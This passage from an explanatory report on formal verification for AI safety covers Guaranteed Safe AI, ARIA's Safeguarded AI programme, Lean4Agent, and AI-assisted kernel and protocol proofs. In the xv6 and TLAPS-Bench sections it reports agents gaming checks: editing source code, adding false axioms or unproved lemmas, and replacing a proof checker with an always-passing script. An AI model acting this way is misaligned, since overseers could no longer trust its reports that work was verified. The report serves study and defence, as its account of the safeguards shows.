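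### Which failures also undermine path rules

Most of these failures affect path rules as well. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes agents that can only propose changes, while a central program rejects any change that would break an invariant. If the budget is $100,000 and two agents propose payments of $45,000 and $60,000, the program approves only one. Sterling proves that the invariants hold even if the agents hallucinate or an attacker manipulates them, but notes that the system will enforce a badly specified invariant just as reliably. If somebody sets the limit for each agent instead of for the whole system, the program approves both payments, $105,000 in total.

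The table compares a path rule with an outcome claim.

| What is wrong | "The customer confirmed the amount before the refund" | "The cars do not collide" |
|---|---|---|
| Checker or theory | The proof about the monitor may be worthless | The proof about the cars may be worthless |
| Definition | A yes about another order may count as confirmation | The model may treat cars as points without length |
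| Program | The deployed monitor may differ from the proved one | The deployed controller may differ from the proved one |
| Records and channels | The log may be false, or a refund may bypass the monitor | The sensors may be wrong, or a command may bypass the monitor |
| Model of consequences | Not needed | The front car may brake harder than assumed, or the rear car more weakly |

Suppose two cars, one behind the other, are travelling at 20 m/s with the required gap of 56.5 m, but the rear car's brakes are worn and deliver only 3 m/s² when the controller commands 4. The front car brakes as hard as it can and would stop 81.5 m ahead of the rear car's starting point. The rear car would need 101.7 m to stop, so it crashes. Its controller kept the required distance and gave the right command in time, so an inspector who checked only its decisions would find no violation. But the theorem's conclusion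 is false for this car, because the proof assumed that the car would brake at the commanded 4 m/s².

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that without a world model, an engineer can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs cause. A path rule needs no model of consequences unless someone claims that following it leads to a good result. Even after verifying an agent's choices against its own beliefs, someone still has to find out whether those beliefs are true.

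### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2023 and 2024, several researchers argued that proofs about outcomes could make even very powerful AI safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, called this the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. They proposed that powerful computers should run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. "Provable contracts" would extend the idea to physical actions by having secure hardware in a drone or a DNA synthesiser check a proof of compliance before the machine acted. The system that wrote the code or proposed the action could remain a black box, because checking a proof does not require trusting its author.

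Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: discovering the necessary knowledge, writing the specification, generating the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They considered the last two the hard ones and expected AI to take them over. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them make it complete. They also argued that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. That is true of valid proofs, but the bugs in Lean show that an AI system can get a checker to accept an invalid one.

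Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described a broader family of methods. A guaranteed safe system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which may produce a full proof or only an upper bound on the probability of harm. They rank world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. A black-box simulator is at level 1, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in any context. The shop's $48 postcondition is a handwritten specification of a limited property, so it would be around level 3.

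Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three answers:

- A model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, that is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000.
- An AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible.
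- Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The second answer is the weakest because people may not be able to read and audit an AI system's internal model, even if it is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and readability may conflict when the model describes human behaviour. They propose letting the model allow a range of human behaviours and having the verifier check the specification against each of them.

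### The critics and the replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

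Dickson thinks the gap is far wider for the threats that worry safety researchers most. Predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that such proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools that produce verified software but does not consider them a substitute for work on AI safety.

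Dickson asks how a buyer can know that a proof about a machine applies to the one on their desk, which might contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot even inspect the machine. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous, intensive inspections.

A reader commenting on Dickson's essay objected that the proposals include much narrower guarantees, such as a synthesiser that cannot make certain known pathogens. This guarantee needs a list of pathogens and a model of the synthesiser, but no simulated human bodies. It is more feasible because it covers less, but it would not stop the machine from making a new pathogen that is not on the list.

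Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct even though nobody knows the temperature. A model that allows for everything the real system might do, and possibly more, is called a sound overapproximation. The RSS rule for following another car works this way, because it allows for the front car braking at any rate up to 8 m/s². A wider range would make the rule more cautious. Allowing for braking at up to 10 m/s² would increase the required gap from 56.5 m to 61.5 m.

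This is a small drawback for a car. For a chatbot, a range wide enough to include everything people might do after reading a message would probably include some harm, which would make a proof of safety impossible. In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic calls the idea that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". The proofs about following distances and aircraft encounters show that they are feasible for systems with a few measurable quantities and well-understood physics. Neither side has an example that covers how people respond to what an AI system writes.

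The guarantee depends on the model, and run-time monitoring checks whether the model fits the world. Mitsch and Platzer's method combines proof with monitoring for this reason. Monitoring is therefore useful even to people who believe in the guarantee, although the same critic says that planning for it would be pointless if they did. Ammann suggests switching to a more conservative controller when measurements contradict the model, and verifying a system for a short period at a time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down.

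### What became of the programme

The largest test of these ideas in the sources is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme, which started in 2024. Its aims were to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

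In late 2025, ARIA stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the work to tools for modelling and proof. In the programme's revised thesis, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

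The programme is starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall's environment is mostly digital messages, which are easier to model than a virus in a human body. ARIA gives other reasons for starting with cybersecurity, mainly that results come faster in information technology. The programme still includes physical systems such as power grids.

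The thesis also shows how the problem has shifted since 2023. Tegmark and Omohundro saw code and proofs as the hard part, whereas Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. The thesis lists Dickson's question about the machine on the desk as an open problem. Anyone who relies on someone else's proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system in question.

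### Lean4Agent as a test case

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, use Lean to verify the workflows of language-model agents before they run. A workflow is a written plan that breaks a task into steps, each with an instruction for the language model. Lean4Agent attaches a precondition and a postcondition to each step and checks that the earlier steps supply whatever each later step needs. For the shop, a simple workflow might be:

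| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Count the returns | The customer is authenticated | *n* is the number of items that came back |
| Confirm the amount | *n* is the number of items that came back | The customer has confirmed $12 × *n* |
| Pay | The customer has confirmed $12 × *n* | The shop has refunded $12 × *n* |

Lean can prove that these steps fit together. If somebody deleted the first step, the check would fail, because nothing would supply *n*. But the proof depends on an assumption called LLMExec:

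For every step, if the precondition holds, the language model can produce a result that satisfies the postcondition.

Any claim about the outcome depends almost entirely on the LLMExec assumption. If the model counts three returned items instead of four, it fails to meet the first postcondition, and the shop refunds $36. The proof doesn't cover this error because LLMExec excludes it by assumption. LLMExec also assumes only that the model *can* produce a correct result, not that it always will. If the model completes each step of a ten-step workflow correctly 95% of the time, independently of the other steps, only about 60% of runs will be correct throughout.

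Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that language models usually do well at short tasks, and they treat it as part of the model rather than something to measure. After a run, Lean4Agent can check whether the steps met their postconditions. In one run, GPT-5.2 followed a verified workflow to fix a fault in the web framework Django. At the step for verifying the fix, it treated the fix as correct although some tests were still failing. Lean4Agent traced the failure to this step, and the agent succeeded after the instructions were revised.

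Such checks can only be as good as the postconditions. Lean can easily confirm that *n* is a whole number, but 3 would pass that check even if it were the wrong answer. In the workflows that Wang and colleagues tested, 158 of the 1,460 conditions needed a language model to judge whether they held.

To test whether the check is useful in practice, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write workflows for two kinds of tasks. For each kind, they randomly picked three workflows that passed the check and three that failed it, and ran them with five language models.

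| Tasks | Success with passing workflows | Success with failing workflows | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software repairs from *SWE-Bench-Verified* | 58.27% | 43.47% | 14.80 points |
| 100 questions about AI papers from *ELAIP-Bench* | 36.60% | 27.53% | 9.07 points |

The average difference is 11.94 percentage points, which Wang and colleagues report as 11.94%. This is good evidence that the check finds real faults. But agents using workflows that had passed the check still failed in about 42% of the repairs and 63% of the questions. In the failed runs, either the model missed a postcondition or meeting them all was not enough to solve the task.

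With only three workflows in each group, the passing ones may also have been better in ways that the check does not examine. Wang and colleagues therefore fixed two failing workflows. In one, later steps referred to earlier findings that the model could no longer see. Restoring this information raised success on the software repairs from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5. A similar fix to a workflow for the questions raised GLM-5's success from 22% to 43%. There were only two fixes, but they link the improvement to specific faults that the check had identified.

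Some of the benefit comes from advice about how to do the task well. Of 40 workflows for the multiple-choice questions, 21 failed the check. When Wang and colleagues removed the conditions that apply to a workflow as a whole, only eight failed. One of these conditions requires the agent to judge each answer option independently of the others. This is a sensible rule for such questions, but somebody who understood the task had to supply it, and Lean only checked whether the workflows followed it.

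### Translating rules into formal language

In Lean4Agent, a language model turns the instructions into preconditions and postconditions before the formal part begins. Wang and colleagues reviewed all 1,460 conditions by hand and found 36 errors, a rate of 2.47%. Correcting them did not change which workflows passed. But 34 of the errors made a condition too permissive and the other two made one too weak, and a checker does not flag either kind of error.

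Most complete specifications can contain a mistake even when the error rate for single conditions is low. The 12 workflows averaged about 122 conditions and three errors each. If errors occurred independently at this rate, only about 5% of workflows of this size would have none.

Results for complete translations are much worse. Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language were correct in meaning. Users of this language describe the available actions, their effects and the goal, so a correct translation needs an accurate small world model as well as an accurate rule. The result comes from a single benchmark, and newer models may do better. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main findings in their review the lowest certainty rating.

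They also found that translations are usually correct in form even when the meaning is wrong. Suppose a language model translates the shop's rule about confirming the exact amount as:

always (refund → once confirmed)

This is a valid formula, and Lean would accept it as part of a policy. But it omits the amount, so an agent could have the customer confirm $36 and then refund $48. A monitor could enforce the formula without error and still allow that refund, and a proof about the monitor would not reveal the mistake.

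A formal rule can also be too strict, like the retail rule in LeanGuard that went beyond the benchmark's policy. These errors are easier to notice because customers and agents encounter them. To find a rule that is too permissive, the shop can test it on runs whose right answer it already knows, as Dennis and Fisher recommend for ethical rules. A run with a confirmation of $36 and a refund of $48 would expose the faulty formula, but only if someone thinks to include it.

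## What outcome proofs cost

An outcome proof requires someone to write such test runs and check each formula for what it leaves out. It also requires writing the specification, building the world model, finding the proof, reviewing what the theorem actually means, and repeating much of this work whenever the system changes. Until recently, finding the proof took so much effort that people gave less attention to the other tasks. AI has made finding proofs much easier, but has helped less with the rest.

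### The baseline: seL4

The usual benchmark for the effort a proof takes is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that manages memory and keeps other programs apart. seL4's developers used Isabelle to prove that its C code matches an abstract specification. Donaldson (2026) reports 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof, including libraries. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years. That is 435 lines of C per person-year, or about two per working day.

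Donaldson also cites a study of seL4 and other large verification projects, which suggests that proof length grows with the square of statement length. If so, and if one short rule needs one unit of proof, four such rules need four units, while a single theorem as long as all four needs 16. An outcome claim that has to mention prices, returns and payments at once would therefore need a longer proof than a list of short path rules of the same total length.

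Changes also took a lot of work. When the seL4 team added a feature called reply capabilities, re-verification took about a person-year. Proofs in more automated tools can be fragile. Engineers at Amazon Web Services found that proofs in the verification language Dafny could fail after small, seemingly unrelated edits. These failures sometimes delayed deployments of a verified program that decides who may do what, much like an agent's monitor.

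Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that verifying seL4 cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering of embedded software, but less than full high-assurance certification. Whether that is expensive depends on the alternative. An aircraft manufacturer may have to pay for certification anyway, whereas the shop would compare a proof with ordinary testing.

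### A kernel verified in 102 days

In September 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, two researchers at MIT, published a proof about xv6, a Unix-like kernel used for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, slightly fewer than seL4. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how they and a team of Claude agents produced the proof in 102 days, starting from only an idea. They paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus the rent for several cloud computers. The proof has about 1.6 million lines in the theorem prover Rocq, of which agents wrote 1.27 million and other tools generated the rest.

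The theorem is about the compiled kernel running on a detailed model of a computer with eight processor cores. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the machine can print only those words or one of a list of permitted errors. This holds no matter how the cores' steps interleave or when the power fails. The theorem also covers several other commands and guarantees that user programs cannot corrupt the kernel.

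The proved property is a safety property, so a machine that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to check that it does print. They have not proved that every program keeps making progress, or that one program cannot spy on another.

The xv6 proof would have taken about seven person-months if both authors had worked on nothing else, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. This comparison is rough because the seL4 proof covers some things that the xv6 proof does not, such as termination, and the xv6 project could build on an existing logic for concurrent programs and an official model of the processor.

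The $3,000 also excludes the authors' time. They typed at least 6,058 prompts to steer the agents, which together contained about three times as much text as their paper. Most were short instructions to finish a particular proof. The longer ones told the agents which abstractions to use, because the agents were bad at inventing them. For the file system, the agents initially wrote specifications about the contents of individual disk blocks. These became unmanageable, so the authors made the agents define files and directories first. Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal, and the authors discarded the work and started again with a more precise request.

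The researchers also had to watch for shortcuts. One agent could not prove a claim about how the kernel allocates files. On one attempt it changed the kernel's source code, and on another it added the missing fact as an axiom. The project's safeguards caught both. The claim turned out to be unprovable because of a kernel bug, one of ten the project found.

Rocq could not catch a different kind of mistake. Near the end of the project, the researchers learned that their theorem about crashes was vacuous because it assumed that every reboot restored the disk's original contents. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that they had not read in full.

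A reader can review a proof of this size because they can skip nearly all of it. The statement about the console depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions, or 0.3% of the total, plus about 21,000 lines of the processor model. But a person has to understand those lines, and 1,591 of them are needed just to specify what the console may print.

The xv6 proof differs most sharply from seL4's in how much work changes take. It was updated 26 times to match new versions of xv6. Among the 25 updates that could be measured, the median took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, because a new check in the C code also changed a specification. Comparing these figures with the person-year for seL4 overstates the progress, because most of the xv6 updates were mechanical, while the seL4 work added a new feature. Strengthening a specification or an invariant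 remained slow, because one change can affect many other files.

### How many proofs AI finds by itself

He et al. also used the seL4 proofs to test automated proving. They trained a small language model to suggest the next step of a proof, used Isabelle to check each suggestion, and searched through the resulting possibilities. Their system proved 77.6% of the seL4 theorems in the test, while Isabelle's standard automatic tool, Sledgehammer, proved 40.3% by itself.

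Most of these theorems are easy, however. The theorems that the system solved account for only 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the test. It solved about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. It also received every statement and supporting definition ready-made.

He and colleagues calculate that their system saves experts 79.8% of the effort of writing proofs. That figure weights every theorem equally, however long its proof is, and 77.6 of the 79.8 points come from theorems that needed no human help. Even when given the first nine-tenths of each human proof, the system completed only 86% of the proofs. Its model is far smaller than the best models of late 2026, so the experience with xv6 is a better guide to what AI can now do with expert help.

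*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models without such help. Its tasks use TLA⁺, a language in which engineers at companies such as Amazon and Microsoft describe how the parts of a large computer system interact. The agent gets a description of a system and a property to prove, and must find the whole proof itself, including the invariants. The hardest tasks cover 70 properties of 12 systems. A property counted as proved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

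| Model and reasoning effort | Properties proved (of 70) | Cost of all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 31 | $329 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 25 | $98 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 30 | $1,086 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum | 15 | $5,602 |

Sol's proofs cost about $11 each, including failed attempts. Higher spending did not reliably produce more proofs, since Terra cost 17 times as much as Sol and proved half as many properties.

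Sol and Astra proved all 15 properties of a protocol that keeps the memories of several processors consistent. These included liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens, so agents can already prove such properties on their own for some real designs. Sol proved none of the 18 properties of ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service. Astra proved that ZooKeeper never has two active leaders in the same period, after finding a compact way to describe which server supports which leader. Terra wrote about 13,000 lines on the same problem and failed, so the right abstraction mattered more than the amount of work, as it did with xv6.

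The agents also tried to cheat. One added a false assumption, which makes anything provable. Another relied on a lemma it had never proved, and a third replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. Cheng and colleagues therefore lock the specification and recheck every proof in a clean environment. A company that buys proofs from an AI system would need similar precautions, though it can reuse them for later proofs.

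While preparing the tasks, the researchers found 46 problems in the specifications. In a specification of the database MongoDB, for example, one transaction could read data from two different points in time. Earlier model checking had missed this error because it used a single router, and the error occurs only with at least two.

### Who writes the specification?

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, measured how much a formal specification helps an agent repair software. They wrote a specification for each of the 500 repairs in *SWE-Bench-Verified*, using the known correct repair as a guide. Claude Opus 4.8 then attempted the repairs under several conditions, with three different verification tools. A repair counted as successful if it passed tests that the agent never saw.

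| What the agent had | Repairs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| No specification or verifier | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| Only the places in the code that need changing | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

An agent that wrote its own specification and tried to verify its code against it failed the tests on about 15% of the repairs, the same share as an agent that wrote no proofs. When Ma and colleagues also required a successful proof against the agent's own specification, the pass rate changed by at most 1.6 percentage points, so the proofs were not the obstacle.

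The specifications were the obstacle. In a separate test, only 56% of those the model wrote passed an audit by other language models. They usually failed because they left something out. For example, a repair may involve three functions, but the agent correctly specifies only one of them, so code can satisfy the specification and still be wrong. Among the agent's specifications, 92% of those for repairs that failed the tests also failed the audit, compared with 51% of those for successful repairs.

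A correct specification helped the agent substantially, and only part of the gain came from showing it where to look. The agent did about seven percentage points better with a specification than when it knew only the location. But Ma and colleagues could write these specifications because they already had the right answer, which someone building a new system does not have.

Passing the tests doesn't prove a repair is good either. The auditors looked for inputs on which a passing repair behaved differently from the known correct one, and found some for 134 of the 425 passing repairs. Some of these differences may be harmless, but many would be errors the tests missed. With the correct formal specification, almost every repair that passed the tests also had a valid proof.

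After someone writes the formal statements, someone else should check that they match the intended meaning. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) shows how easily this checking falls behind. Garg used AI agents to translate research papers on subjects such as auctions and voting into Lean. The collection contains 20 complete papers and 986,391 lines of Lean, none of which Garg wrote by hand. The tokens for the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost about $16,000 at list price, or around $1,000 per paper.

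Lean guarantees that the proofs are correct, but not that a formal theorem matches the one in the paper. Garg built a dashboard for people to compare the two versions side by side, but reports that it has "only been sparsely used". For now, language models compare them, and they may repeat the mistakes of the models that translated the theorems. Garg says that translating statements is the most common source of errors and that the human check is the main bottleneck. Most researchers cannot read Lean well enough to do this check. Garg is unsure whether the library correctly defines one well-known method for choosing between uncertain options.

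### What carries over to autonomous systems

The figures for finding and repeating proofs should also apply to the digital parts of an autonomous system, because the states of these parts are data and an engineer can write down exactly which steps are possible. Examples include the monitor that checks an agent's tool calls, the function that calculates a refund, and the messages vehicles exchange to agree to form a platoon.

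Kernels are unusually good candidates for proof because much of their specification already exists. The developers of xv6 could follow decades of Unix convention, and the organization that maintains the RISC-V processor design publishes a formal model of it. The proof exposed a bug even in this model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich checked the rest of their model of the computer by running short test programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, and proving that the model could produce the results they observed.

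Road traffic has no official model and no reference copy to run tests on. Engineers can compare a model with recorded drives, but the recordings don't show what other drivers might do. Engineers also have to choose what to assume. The proof that a car will reach the hard shoulder assumes that the surrounding traffic holds its speed. Proof search, however easy, cannot show whether this is reasonable on a given motorway.

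The AI results above also don't involve the kind of mathematics that describes moving cars. Strauss and Mitsch had to supply lemmas by hand to complete their braking proof in KeYmaera X. AI may well be able to find such lemmas, but the costs for kernels and databases don't measure that. The Japanese researchers who extended RSS estimated that engineers need a few weeks to develop the rule for a complex driving scenario. AI could shorten the part of that time spent on proofs.

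The choice of method can shift work from computers to people. In Kamali and colleagues' study of vehicle platoons, the checks that took seconds instead of hours needed a simplified model built by hand.

The braking proof takes less work to maintain than the xv6 kernel proof. The braking theorem holds for any controller that stays within its limits and for any values of the braking rates. A carmaker that retrains its neural network or fits better brakes can therefore keep the same proof, as long as it keeps the monitor in place and measures the brakes again. The xv6 proof is about one particular compiled program, so every change to the code requires an update to the proof.

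### A budget for the refund agent

The following illustrative budget uses assumed hours and values an engineer's time at $100 an hour. One column covers enforcing the shop's four path rules with a monitor and proving that the monitor applies them correctly. The other covers proving that every case closes with the right amount refunded. The shop would pay for the outcome proof on top of the path rules, because it would still have to authenticate customers and ask for confirmation.

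| Work | Four path rules | Outcome claim |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | 8 hours | 40 hours |
| Building the model | 8 hours | 60 hours |
| Finding the proof | 4 hours and $50 for AI | 20 hours and $500 for AI |
| Reviewing what was proved | 8 hours | 40 hours |
| **First version** | **$2,850** | **$16,500** |
| Each later change | 3 hours and $10 for AI | 15 hours and $50 for AI |
| **First year, with ten changes** | **$5,950** | **$32,000** |

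Most of the specification for the path rules already exists as a written policy. The modelling mainly involves listing the agent's tools and making sure that no refund can bypass the monitor.

The outcome claim raises questions that the four rules don't. The shop has to decide what it owes if the customer used a discount code, paid partly with a gift card or returned a damaged item. The model has to include a payment service that sometimes fails, a clerk who refunds the same order by phone and customers who never answer. To prove that every case closes, the engineer also has to assume that the human colleague who takes over stalled cases eventually handles them.

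AI accounts for only 3% of the cost of the first version of the outcome claim, so free tokens would hardly change the total. If the specification took twice as long as planned, the cost would rise by $4,000. Before AI could find such proofs, an engineer would have had to find the proof by hand. If that had taken 400 hours, the first version would have cost $54,000, three-quarters of it for the proof.

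The budget leaves out some running costs. The proof holds only if the returns database is correct, so somebody should occasionally recount a sample of parcels. A monitor may also lower task success by blocking legitimate steps.

If a typical mistake costs somebody $12, the outcome claim would have to prevent about 2,700 mistakes to pay for itself in the first year. A small shop would do better to pay for only part of it. After the shop spends the 40 hours deciding what it owes, a programmer can turn those decisions into a function and add it to the monitor, which then blocks any refund that differs from the function's result. Programming and testing would take another 16 hours, bringing the total cost to $5,600. The monitor would then stop the $36 refund, but the shop would have no proof that the function is right or that every case closes.
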